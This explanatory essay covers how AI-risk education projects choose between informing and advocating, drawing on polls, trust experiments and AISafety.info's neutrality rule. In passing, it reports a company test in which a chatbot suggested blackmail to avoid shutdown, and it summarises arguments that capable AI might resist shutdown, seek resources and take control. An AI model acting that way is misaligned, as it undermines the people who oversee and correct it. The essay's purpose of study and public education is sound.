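# Informing and Advocating in AI Risk Communication: How Public-Education Projects on AI Safety Are Built

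## What it means to inform or to advocate about AI risk

Public education about AI risk explains to non-specialists how artificial intelligence could cause harm on a very large scale. Charities, volunteers, journalists and paid video makers produce it in the form of articles, courses, videos and chatbots. They all have to decide whether to only explain the danger or also advocate a response, such as a law or a halt to some kind of research.

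A catastrophic risk from AI is a risk of harm to very large numbers of people, for instance from a disease engineered with an AI system's help. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future prospects, as might happen if AI systems took control permanently. Researchers who take these risks seriously usually reason as follows. Companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, and they may succeed. Developers train these systems on examples and rewards rather than writing their goals line by line, and they cannot yet reliably check what goals a system has learned. Having more resources and staying switched on help with almost any long-range goal, so a capable system with the wrong goals could come into conflict with people and win. Some critics doubt that such systems are near, some doubt that they would seek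 resources or try to stay switched on, and some expect developers to notice and correct the problem in time.

Telling people about AI risk is a form of risk communication, the exchange of information about a danger between those who study or manage it and those it may affect. The US National Academy of Sciences defines it as an "interactive process" in which people, groups and institutions exchange opinions as well as information. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a guide for organisations that work on existential risk, quotes that definition and lists four functions: helping people understand a risk, changing their behaviour, building trust in the institutions that manage the risk, and giving people a way to take part in decisions about it. A communicator can help people understand a risk without wanting them to do anything in particular, but must decide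 which behaviour is better before trying to change it.

### Informing, persuading and advocating

Here is one finding, written up in three ways. It comes from an experiment by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude.

- Informing: "In a company's test, a chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid shutdown. Some researchers see an early sign of a serious problem; others think the test was too artificial to show much."
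- Persuading: "In a company's test, a chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid shutdown. AI is on course to escape human control, and you should be worried."
- Advocacy: "In a company's test, a chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid shutdown. Congress should forbid companies to train more capable systems until they can prove that those systems will accept it."

The same statement about AI risk can be used to inform, persuade or advocate, depending on the communicator's aim. Informing aims to leave people better able to judge for themselves, whatever they conclude. Persuading aims to move them to a conclusion the communicator chose in advance, which may be a belief rather than a policy. Advocacy is public support for a particular policy or course of action. Lobbying, as tax and charity law define it, is the part of advocacy that seeks to influence legislation.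 One way to tell informing from persuading is to ask what would count as failure. Suppose a reader follows the evidence from a safety test, understands why some researchers are alarmed, and decides that the test was too artificial to matter. A communicator who wanted to inform that reader has succeeded, but one who wanted to persuade the reader to share the alarm has failed.

A text can argue as hard as it can that AI risk is real without taking a side on any policy, so informing, persuading and advocating don't fit on a single scale from mild to strong. AISafety.info, a community-written website, says that it informs about extinction risk and does not advocate any particular policy. That commitment doesn't limit how hard its writers may argue that the risk is real.

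Advocates also do not always need to persuade people that AI could cause extinction. In 2026, labor unions and a conservative think tank joined people from the AI safety movement in signing a declaration of AI policy priorities, including "Keeping Humans In Charge". These allies do not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. They could sign without sharing those fears, since a union, for example, can want people in charge of AI to protect its members' jobs.

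People often use "inform" to mean more than informing. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* treats "inform people about AI risk" as too vague a goal and suggests a better one: to inform people about AI risks so as to motivate them towards certain careers. By the definitions above, that is persuasion by means of information. The guide considers persuasion a legitimate aim, but considers it unethical to present information selectively, leave out information that conflicts with the message, or frame it manipulatively. Everyone who writes or speaks has to frame a subject by choosing which aspects to stress. When physicians described surgery by its potential gains instead of its potential losses, patients perceived less harm and accepted riskier procedures more readily. Even the informing version of the blackmail sentence steers its readers a little, since someone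 chose to tell them about that experiment and not about a dull one. Someone who wants to inform can't eliminate this influence, but can look for it, for instance by testing a draft on readers, and correct for it.

### Why AI risk is a hard case

Research on risk communication mostly concerns medicine and government warnings about hazards. A doctor who tells a patient that an operation goes wrong for 1 person in 20 can base that number on records of past operations. There are no past human extinctions to count, so any probability of extinction from AI is a judgment based on arguments, perhaps good ones. The usual advice for lay audiences, to write "1 in 5 people" instead of "20% of people", does not help here because there is no group of cases for the "5" to refer to.

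When people cannot measure a risk themselves, they tend to rely on experts, and experts disagree widely about AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, have warned that it could cause human extinction. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for that work, has dismissed the idea. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in 2026 that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. The newspaper cited no survey, and its claim depends heavily on the word "imminent". A researcher can think today's systems pose no threat to the species and still worry about the systems of ten years from now. A writer who treats these as one question will misreport both camps.

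The technology also changes within months. In May 2023, the best-known systems were chatbots that answered one message at a time. Two years later, companies were selling agents that wrote and ran software for long stretches on their own. A page about what AI cannot do may be wrong by the time someone reads it, and readers who notice one outdated claim have some reason to doubt the rest.

The guide uses a scheme for climate change, taken from the scholar Palmlund, that separates the people who generate a risk from those who research it, those who bear it, those who arbitrate and those who inform the public. With AI, the same people often hold several of these roles. Heads of the companies that build the technology have signed warnings about it. Jeffrey Ladish, once a security engineer at Anthropic, founded a nonprofit that researches how AI can evade human control, and he also appears in popular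 videos about the danger. Some of the groups that now recruit video makers want an immediate halt to all work on superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Their explanations may still be true, but a listener can fairly ask whether they have left things out to support their demands. Their opponents have interests too. Political committees with backing from Meta and OpenAI call the AI safety community "doomers" and accuse it of impeding American progress.

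The guide also uses a distinction from the risk scholar Ortwin Renn that helps explain why better facts rarely end these disputes. Some disputes about risk concern technical evidence, some concern whether the people in charge deserve trust, and some concern values. Clear information helps with the first kind. The other two call for dialogue, and disputes over values may also need mediation. People disagree about AI in all three ways at once: over what the experiments show, whether to believe companies that warn about their own products, and how much progress is worth giving up for safety. An explainer can help with the technical dispute, but its writers can easily mistake a reader's distrust for ignorance.

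### From forum posts to mass campaigns

For years, people who worried about AI wrote mainly for one another. In the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, made many of the arguments in long blog posts, and from 2009 the forum LessWrong attracted readers willing to learn a specialized vocabulary. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the arguments to universities and technology companies. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade to convince elite institutions that existential risk from AI deserved their attention. The general public heard about AI risk mainly through newspapers and films.

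Two documents from the spring of 2023 brought AI risk to a much wider audience. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter that called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter is advocacy because it proposes a specific course of action, and a reader can share the worry behind it and still oppose the pause.

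On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence, 22-word statement. Its signatories held that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority", and they named pandemics and nuclear war as other risks to whole societies. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement proposes no law, pause or agency, so people who disagree about those measures could all sign it. It is not neutral, because anyone who signs it asserts that the danger is serious enough to list with nuclear war. But it is persuasion with hardly any advocacy, since calling the risk "a global priority" commits signatories to no particular measure. It also provides little information. Readers learn that some eminent people are worried, but not why, how AI might cause extinction, or how likely that is.

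Later efforts aimed directly at the public. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers, and by 2026 several AI safety groups were running mass campaigns through online video creators.

### What Americans think, and how much it weighs with them

The public these campaigns address is already uneasy about AI. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of US adults think AI is developing too quickly in their country, while 8% think it is developing too slowly. The figures come from a late-September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC. Majorities of both parties chose "too quickly", with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is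 developing too fast* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults also call it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, while only about half say the same about promoting innovation. The 64% figure looks solid, since Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63% in February, even though 16% of its respondents answered "not sure".

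Wording can still change survey answers considerably, so Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent US surveys for Our World in Data. Roser included only surveys with randomly drawn respondents, not online polls that anyone can join. More people were negative than positive in all five, but the size of the gap depended on the answer choices. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did, leaving 52% more concerned and 9% more excited. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected the reverse. In Pew's survey, the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. Little of that shift is recent, though. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 50% were more concerned than excited in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026,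 a difference that sampling error alone could produce.

The wording of a poll matters even more when the question is about extinction. In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73% were somewhat or very concerned. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk, which seems fair as long as it isn't read as a belief that extinction is likely. A few months earlier, the magazine *The Argument* asked registered voters whether humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 27% said it was (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A campaigner could accurately quote the first figure and a sceptic the second, because the two polls asked different questions.

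All these figures measure opinion, or what people think when asked. Salience is how important people consider an issue relative to others. The same poll by *The Argument* measured both. Only 6% of the 3,008 voters named AI as one of their two top issues, and 25% thought human extinction from AI was likely but didn't rank AI that high. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely ranked two other issues above AI.

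Other polls show the same ordering, with very different numbers. In June, the polling firm Echelon Insights (2026) asked voters for the biggest and second biggest issues facing the country. Four percent named AI in either place, against 46% for the cost of living. In October, 35% of adults counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), a report on another AP-NORC poll. The two AI figures are not directly comparable, because Echelon's respondents could name only two issues, while AP-NORC's could call many important. In the AP-NORC poll, 85% named the economy and 69% health care. AI may well have become more salient to voters over the summer, but these two polls cannot show it. On election day in November, the economy was the top issue for about 4 in 10 voters and the state of democracy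 for about 3 in 10, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), which leaves roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues combined.

The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the public ranks extinction last among its worries about AI, after job losses and the effect on human relationships.

The gap between opinion and salience affects advocates and informers differently. An advocate who wants a law already has majority opinion on the broad question of pace, but lacks voters who will hold politicians to it. An informer has not necessarily failed if people rank AI risk low among their concerns, because someone can understand the argument about extinction, find it plausible and still care more about the rent.

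It is uncertain whether explanation can raise the salience of AI risk at all. Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, argue that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives, and Yank-Jacobs fears that only a crisis will change this. Jain compares the issue to abortion, where polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans once it happened. Data centers may be an early example of such a visible effect, since people can see them from the road. In figures that EconoTimes collected, 72% of adults opposed having one in their community, and 30% of Gallup's respondents called data-center construction extremely important to their vote for Congress.

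## Deciding whether a project should inform or advocate

AISafety.info and the campaign group ControlAI both tell visitors to their websites that AI could cause human extinction. AISafety.info leaves visitors to decide what governments should do about it, while ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligent AI, with a "take action" button directly below. People who run such projects argue, mostly in blog posts and strategy documents, about which approach does more good. Social scientists have run experiments on the narrower question of whether experts lose the public's trust when they campaign.

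### The case for informing only

A decision about AI policy depends partly on how dangerous AI is and partly on what people would give up to be safer, such as faster medical research or a lead over China. AI researchers know more than most people about the danger, but they have no special authority on how much voters should value faster medical research. An explainer that describes the risks without recommending a policy leaves that trade-off to the people it affects.

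An advocate can reply that people who hear a recommendation can still decide for themselves, as patients do when they refuse an operation their doctor recommends. If a project gives its reasons, describes the alternatives and separates the evidence from its recommendation, readers can judge the recommendation too. This reply is mostly right. Respect for the audience rules out manipulation but not advice, so a project that only informs needs some further reason to take no position on policy.

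Credibility may be a reason to inform rather than advocate. Some people stop reading when they notice that someone wants something from them, and opponents of AI safety tell the public that it is a lobby. A sceptic who would close a campaign's website at the first mention of a law might read a plain account of the same evidence to the end.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, draws the opposite lesson from the same distrust. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) argues that audiences are numb to ordinary politics and know when someone is manipulating them. On this view, people dislike evasion more than demands, and a speaker earns trust by being blunt about both the danger and the remedy. MIRI accepts that some people may discount it or stop inviting it in the short term, but expects its reputation for straight talk to last.

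A project that takes no side on policy can also reach people in both parties. A teacher in Texas and a union organiser in Michigan could use the same explainer, but perhaps not if it ended by endorsing a bill whose sponsor one of them despises. Losing that reach would matter more for AI than for most issues, because people in both parties are already uneasy about it.

But advocacy can also cross party lines. Progressive Democrats of America and the Congress of Christian Leaders both signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. garrison (2026) argues in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* that even openly partisan support does little harm to an issue that is already popular. For example, when Senator Bernie Sanders came out against Flock surveillance cameras, many people on the right wrote that they disliked him but agreed with him.

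That argument rests on a handful of examples, and it concerns what happens to the issue, not to the speaker. What happens to the speaker matters a great deal here, because an explainer that half the country dislikes loses those readers, while an advocate can accept the same dislike if the policy passes.

People who agree that AI could kill everyone also disagree about what to do. MIRI wants the major powers to shut down development of the most capable AI systems worldwide. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required much less. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, describes it in MIRI's 2025 essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the researcher Katja Grace (2026) lists disputes with colleagues who share her concern. Some worry about over-regulation, some fear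 that a halt to AI development might never end, and some think the public is too unpredictable to stir up. If a website written by people from all these camps endorsed one policy, it would misrepresent many of its own writers.

Grace responds to the worry about choosing the wrong policy by arguing that regulating AI too much would do far less harm than regulating it too little. She thinks badly designed rules would mostly slow AI down by accident, which she would welcome. To her, refusing to stop AI for fear of never restarting it is like being on fire and refusing water for fear of never getting warm again. If she is right, people can campaign for a general slowdown and leave the details for later. However, her comparison depends on the danger being very large. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and expects AI to cure many diseases could accept everything in an explainer about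 AI risk and still think a slowdown would do more harm than good. Policy disagreement is therefore a good reason for a project with many authors not to advocate, but a weaker reason for a small group that already agrees.

Finally, explanations tend to stay useful longer than policy proposals. California's legislature took up SB 1047 in February 2024, weakened it and passed it in August, and the governor vetoed it in September. A page that urged readers to support the bill would have been useful for about seven months. The argument for why a capable system might try to stay switched on has hardly changed since Bostrom's 2014 book.

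Durability is the weakest of the five reasons for informing only, because advocates can produce durable material too. MIRI, which is not neutral, also values such material. In its strategy, it separates "rock" content, such as books and websites that stay useful for years, from "wave" content, such as social media posts that follow the news, and says that work should probably start with the rock. A demand as broad as "shut it down" lasts as long as any explanation, and a neutral page still goes out of date if it describes current systems. A long useful life also matters little to someone who expects the important decisions soon.

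### The case for advocacy

Many advocates expect the important decisions soon. Vael Gates, who founded the grassroots group Humans in Control, argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026) that there is probably little time left to slow AI down and that too few people are acting on this. Gates thinks grassroots groups have received far too little money compared with the rest of AI safety, and that more would make a difference within weeks, not months. If Gates is right about the timing, a project that patiently builds public understanding may succeed too late to affect those decisions.

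Gates's post is partly an appeal for funds. Most of the groups it lists wrote their own descriptions, and Gates says nobody has independently verified them. But the main problem with the argument from urgency is that having little time also makes it more harmful to back the wrong measure, because there may be no time to try another. Urgency also doesn't mean that everyone should campaign. MIRI expects disaster unless governments act, but it leaves protests and grassroots organising to others because they don't suit its strengths. A team of volunteer writers with no policy staff could leave lobbying to others for the same reason.

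Advocates also argue that concern without a proposed remedy may change nothing. Their best example is that AI has low salience even among voters who fear it. *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026), an article for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, also treats this low salience as the main thing to change. According to MIRI, regulation becomes more likely as more people call for it, because elected politicians want to please their constituents. People need to hear about a measure before they can call for it.

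ControlAI's work in Canada is an example of what a specific request can achieve. Ishual (2026), who leads that work, reports in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* briefing more than 135 Canadian lawmakers since July 2025, for at least half an hour each. After little more than a year, more than 40 parliamentarians publicly support the group's statement, nearly one in ten of Canada's roughly 430 senators and members of parliament. An online glossary seems unlikely to achieve this. Still, a signature commits a politician to much less than a vote does, and nobody knows how many of the 40 would have signed a similar statement after reading a good explainer.

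Defenders of informing can reply that one project can explain the problem and another can offer the remedy. Someone who becomes worried after reading AISafety.info can find ControlAI in seconds. MIRI's own plan depends on understanding at least as much as on pressure. MIRI believes policymakers will pass strong enough laws only if they "actually get it", meaning they understand why misaligned AI would kill everyone, including their own children. So it set out to produce a website with the basic case, a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference. A neutral project could have written much of this explanatory material.

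A project can also persuade people and ask them to act without advocating a policy. Katja Grace (2026), for example, proposes in *Memo* a membership group called Firebell. Members would sign a short text calling AI a grave and urgent danger to everyone, then "make noise" about it at family dinners, on social media or by ringing bells at eight every evening. This would give worried people something to do, though someone else would have to get a law passed.

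### Does keeping quiet about policy mislead people?

The advocates' remaining argument is about honesty. MIRI reports that many people at more cautious organisations agree with it in private but say a watered-down version in public. Soares thinks this is cowardly and ineffective. He describes a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim any of them made was that future AI might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official replied that they had much bigger worries, including that superintelligence could wipe out humanity in a process that could start in as little as three years.

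Soares's main political example is SB 1047. He had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for rules with real force. The drafters did neither, and politicians kept describing AI regulation as a gift to China or to the largest technology companies. Soares concludes that the politicians never understood the bill as a response to a threat to human life. He finds this natural, because supporters who really believed that everyone might die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports. He writes that the mismatch looks "fishy" and that people notice it. A friend of his who helped write the bill concluded instead that it was slightly too controversial and might have become law if it had asked for less. Soares concedes that the events fit both accounts.

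Soares puts more weight on the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which does not soften its message. Of about seven national security professionals asked for an endorsement, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares acknowledges that most people who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, some of whom praised the book privately. The endorsements show that blunt claims about extinction don't automatically repel serious people. They give little evidence about readers who would never have agreed to open the book, who are the people a neutral explainer is most meant to reach. The friend who worked on SB 1047 was also impressed by the endorsements, but pointed out that candour working in 2025 doesn't mean it would have worked in 2023.

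Soares criticizes people who fear extinction but talk about something milder. AISafety.info deliberately talks about extinction but makes no recommendation, which deceives nobody as long as readers know that the writers may have one. But if every writer on a site favours a halt to AI development, and the site presents a halt as one option among six, readers will probably think the writers are undecided. The site can fix this by stating who its writers are and what most of them think. The argument from honesty therefore supports disclosure, and it supports advocacy only for people who can't disclose their views without arguing for them.

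### Pielke's four roles

Projects have more options than explaining or campaigning. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. describes four roles experts can take towards people who have a decision to make. He illustrates them with the example of a visitor to a town who wants somewhere to eat.

- The pure scientist publishes research without regard to who will use it, like someone who hands the visitor a paper on nutrition. MIRI came nearest to this when it worked mainly on the technical problem of building very capable AI safely. The fit is loose, because MIRI always wanted its research to prevent a catastrophe.
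- The science arbiter answers factual questions and stops there, like a hotel concierge who tells the visitor whether there is a Thai restaurant nearby. AISafety.info is closest to this role. *Volunteer projects*, a list on the sister site AISafety.com, describes it as a single place for learning about AI safety, built by the volunteer team of the video maker Rob Miles.
- The issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, ideally to one restaurant. ControlAI does this when it calls for a ban on superintelligent AI.
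- The honest broker of policy alternatives hands over a guide to all the restaurants and lets the visitor pick. For AI, that would mean setting out a halt, licensing, legal liability for developers and no new rules at all, with the likely effects of each. None of the projects discussed here does this in full.

Under Pielke's scheme, a promise not to advocate a particular policy is ambiguous. A project can keep it by avoiding policy, as an arbiter does, or by covering many policies evenly, as a broker does. A broker is more useful to readers who have accepted the danger and want to know what can be done, but the broker's job is much harder. Pielke thinks it usually takes a group of people with differing views, because any one person's list of options will lean towards their favourite. A volunteer project has many people, but their views may not differ enough, since people who volunteer to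 write about AI safety are presumably already worried about it.

Pielke also says when each role makes sense. When a tornado is approaching, everyone wants to survive, and an arbiter can tell them where it is heading. On abortion, people want different things, so more facts will not produce agreement. Experts who offer only "the science" in such a dispute often become what he calls stealth issue advocates, who push one choice while claiming to report facts. AI policy resembles the abortion case because people disagree about values, and the facts are also uncertain. An arbiter can therefore safely answer "How do developers train a model?" but risks becoming a stealth advocate when answering "Do we need a pause?"

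MIRI avoids this charge by being open about its advocacy, so readers are unlikely to mistake it for an arbiter. In its end-of-year update, it describes its new focus as "informing policymakers and the general public about the dire situation" and says in the same sentence that it is trying to mobilise a response (MIRI, 2024). Elsewhere it calls its communications "instrumental support for our policy objective".

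### Does advocacy cost trust?

People who choose to inform rather than advocate often assume that an expert who campaigns loses credibility. Researchers have tested this mainly with climate scientists and found that it depends on what the expert asks for.

The best-known experiment, which John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran in the summer of 2014 and published in 2017, concerns ordinary policy advice. According to a co-author's account in The Conversation, participants read a biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post by him. Eos reported that the team wrote posts at six levels of advocacy. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that, among the 1,235 Americans who took part, Wilson kept his credibility when he discussed policy options, when he urged people to act and even when he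 made one specific recommendation. He lost some credibility only when he called for new nuclear power plants.

This is good news for advocates, because Kotcher's team showed that moderate advice does not ruin a scientist's reputation, but they could have missed a small loss. With six versions of the post, only about 206 people would have read each one. Comparing groups of that size would probably not reveal a loss smaller than about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's answers spread.

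Beall, Myers and colleagues, in *Controversy matters*, looked more closely at why the nuclear plants made a difference. They varied the topic (flu, marijuana, climate change or severe weather) and had the scientist offer only information, an uncontroversial solution or a controversial one. According to a later review by Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, climate scientists were more credible when they proposed something mild, such as an education campaign, than when they only gave information. Recommending regulation brought no such gain. So a modest suggestion can make an expert look more helpful, as long as it isn't controversial.

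In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023) recruited 4,260 Americans the following summer for *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*. Half of them read about the endorsement, while the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Zhang then compared the two groups separately among people who preferred Trump and people who preferred Biden, 3,885 in all.

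Among Trump supporters, the message cut trust in *Nature* as a well-informed source by 0.85 standard deviations and trust in its impartiality by 0.63. Trump supporters who had not read about the endorsement rated the journal's knowledge only 0.39 standard deviations lower than Biden supporters did, so one short text lowered that rating by more than twice the existing partisan gap. Biden supporters trusted the journal's knowledge slightly more after reading the message (0.11) and its impartiality no more than before.

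The loss of trust also changed what people chose to read. Zhang offered participants articles from several sources on how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants. In the comparison group, 37% of Trump supporters asked for the *Nature* article. The share was 14 percentage points (38%) lower among those who knew about the endorsement. Trust in US scientists in general also fell, by 0.13 standard deviations for perceived knowledge and 0.16 for perceived impartiality. The endorsement reduced trust, but Zhang found little evidence that it changed anyone's opinion of Biden or Trump.

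Zhang's message summarised *Nature*'s criticism of Trump as well as its endorsement, so some of the damage may have come from the criticism. Participants answered only once, so nobody knows how long the damage lasted. Zhang reconciles the result with Kotcher's by placing advocacy on a continuum, where telling people how to vote is a stronger form than recommending a policy. That is plausible, but the experiments also differ in other ways. Kotcher's involved an invented individual, while Zhang's involved a famous journal, and only Zhang's mentioned Trump to his supporters.

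Protest seems to fall in between. Thürmer and colleagues asked Americans for their impressions of two environmental scientists based on short profiles. In the first experiment (491 people), one scientist attended rallies and wrote to politicians, and the other gave public lectures and talked to the media. Participants thought the activist slightly less competent and more hypocritical, but no less persuasive. In the second (636 people), the activist engaged in civil disobedience and the other scientist only taught and did research. Participants again thought the activist less competent and more hypocritical, and this time some distrust extended to the scientist's field.

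These negative effects are small. Thürmer and colleagues planned the second experiment around an effect of 0.15 on a standardised scale, the size they had found in the first. Kotcher's team would probably have missed an effect that small. Two features of the design may also have enlarged the effect. Every participant saw an activist and a non-activist side by side, which readers of a website rarely do. And in the first experiment, the activist told participants that he or she saw no strong divide between research and activism, which is close to admitting the bias that sceptics suspect.

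Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, used the larger sample, 2,856 Americans, to test whether a scientist's support for a climate protest helps the cause. They predicted that it would reduce support for oil and gas drilling, but it did not. Thürmer and colleagues point out that marching in the protest harmed the scientist's credibility no more than endorsing it did. But the experiment didn't include a scientist who took no position on the protest, so it can't show how much either choice harms credibility compared with staying silent.

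Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* and found that in most countries a majority trusts scientists and wants them more involved in policymaking. In the United States, however, opinion differs by party. Thürmer and colleagues cite a survey in which 51% of Americans wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates, with support at 67% among Democrats and 35% among Republicans. A project that takes the worldwide result as public support for campaigning may find that this support comes mostly from people who already agree with it.

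### From climate and elections to AI

None of these experiments was about AI, and the differences don't all point the same way.

AI does not yet divide Americans by party as climate change does, so a popular recommendation about AI is more like Wilson's uncontroversial one than like an endorsement of Biden. Most adults already want the government to keep AI under human control, so an explainer that recommends this probably loses few readers. Demanding a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI is much more contentious, and may affect readers more like the recommendation to build nuclear plants.

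Other differences make advocacy look riskier for AI. Wilson had a scientist's authority, and *Nature* covers research that most scientists accept. Many people who explain AI risk are not scientists, and experts disagree about whether the risk is real, so a reader who sees facts presented alongside a demand for a ban can't check them against a consensus. Zhang adds that people who are unsure how good a source is may judge it by whether they agree with it, and that they are less likely to do this with a source they already know well. Few people know AISafety.info well, so many readers may judge it this way.

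Public suspicion about motives also matters. *There is not one public*, a 2026 study of how different American audiences judge scientists, cites a 2016 Pew report in which only 23% of adults thought concern for the public's interests influenced climate scientists' findings most of the time. Many people who warn about AI also build it or campaign about it, so the public has at least as much reason to ask what these people stand to gain as it does with climate scientists.

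An explainer also needs the respect of AI researchers, who can correct its mistakes or tell journalists to ignore it. *Advocacy*, a 2025 study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes the worry that scientists who advocate lose the public's trust from the worry that they lose their colleagues' trust. Kotcher, Zhang and Thürmer measured only the public's trust.

Zhang's finding about surprise may be the most useful one for AI projects. Before telling participants anything, Zhang asked how likely they thought it was that *Nature* had endorsed a candidate. Trump supporters who thought it not at all likely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were certain that it had. If AI audiences react the same way, ControlAI loses little trust by making demands, because visitors to a campaign expect them. A reference site that promised not to take sides and then took one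 would lose much more.

### Conditions that favour each choice

Informing without advocating makes most sense for a project whose writers don't agree on a policy and whose readers would avoid a campaign. Examples include sites for schools, journalists or civil servants, and sites that want sceptics to trust them as a reference. The project should also have some reason to think that its readers don't understand the risk. Readers who already believe that AI could cause extinction, but worry more about paying the rent, won't gain much from another explanation of the danger, though they might from a clear account of the policy options.

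Advocacy suits a small group that agrees on a demand, expects a decision within a year or two, and has staff who can follow a bill through its amendments. It also suits a group whose audience is already worried and wants to know what to ask for. Such a group can accept losing the trust of some opponents if it does not need their votes. The evidence gives it no reason to hide its recommendation, but some reason to avoid endorsing candidates.

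A project should also consider what other organisations are doing. MIRI's first reason for speaking bluntly in 2024 was that hardly anyone else did, which left a gap it was well placed to fill. By November 2026 ControlAI, Pause AI, Humans in Control and others were making public demands, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* had argued that a broader base might be the only way for the field to get what it wants. A new project following MIRI's reasoning would look for what is missing now, which Gates thinks is still grassroots advocacy. Plain guides to the policy options, written by people who disagree about them, also seem scarce.

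A team that is unsure whether to inform or advocate can start by informing, because switching from informing to advocating is easier than the reverse. Readers of an explainer can accept that the team behind it has reached a conclusion, especially if the team announces the change and runs the campaign under another name. A group that has spent two years calling for a ban will find it much harder to convince a sceptic that its page on the arguments against a ban is fair.

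## Writing a rule about neutrality

A project that decides not to advocate still has to tell its writers what they may argue. For example, writers need to know whether they can write that extinction from AI is likely or only that some researchers think so, and whether they must give the case against a pause in AI training if they explain how one would work. A neutrality rule is a written statement of the questions on which a project takes no side and how it presents them. Editors can use it to settle disagreements over a draft, and readers can hold the project to it.

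### AISafety.info's statement of purpose

Volunteers and paid editors write AISafety.info together, and its rule is a few sentences long. *What is this site about?* begins by defining the site's main subject as dangers that could cause human extinction, that come from future systems able to outsmart people, and that arise because an AI acts in ways its designers and users did not intend. This excludes a terrorist who uses a chatbot to design a plague and a government that uses obedient AI to stay in power forever.

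The site also aims to inform people about the risk of extinction "rather than to advocate for any particular policy to address it". This promise rules out only advocacy for particular policies, so a writer could keep it while arguing that governments should do far more about AI.

The site then specifies that its content should reflect "the views of AI safety researchers in general". This clause matters most, because it determines who counts as an expert. People mostly use the term "AI safety" in the context of existential risk, as a footnote in AISafety.info's *What is AI safety?* explains. An AI safety researcher is therefore usually someone who already thought that risk worth a career. These researchers have thought more than most people about whether the risk deserves attention, but few people who dismiss it would have joined the field.

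According to the site, safety researchers often disagree substantially, and when they do, its writers try to represent "all of the major positions". The site does not define "major" or say how much space each position should get.

### Which questions the rule covers

Any neutrality rule has to settle which questions it covers, whose views count on them, and how writers divide the space. It helps to sort the questions by kind:

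- Facts: How do developers train a model?
- Probability: How likely is AI to cause human extinction this century?
- Seriousness: Does that danger deserve more attention than deepfakes or job losses?
- Policy: Should governments pause the training of more powerful systems?

A project can be neutral on some of these and not on others. AISafety.info promises to be neutral on policy but to follow safety researchers on probability and seriousness.

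AISafety.info's *A case for AI safety* is a fair test of what a neutrality rule allows. In *Community Feedback Request*, the team describes the article as the one piece someone could read on the subject if they had no time for anything else. Its title makes clear that it is an argument, and AISafety.info's parallel introduction, *Intro to AI safety*, openly states that it will "build a case for" existential risk.

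Most of the article is the usual argument that a capable system with the wrong goals could take control from people. It adds that companies may build smarter-than-human AI within a decade, and that if such a system took control, it might kill people because they could resist, or it might simply use up what they need to live.

The writers leave some questions open. They say experts argue over whether people will lose control of AI. They also say that no policy plan has wide support, that a growing group wants to slow or stop development as a first step, and that nobody can currently enforce a pause across companies and countries.

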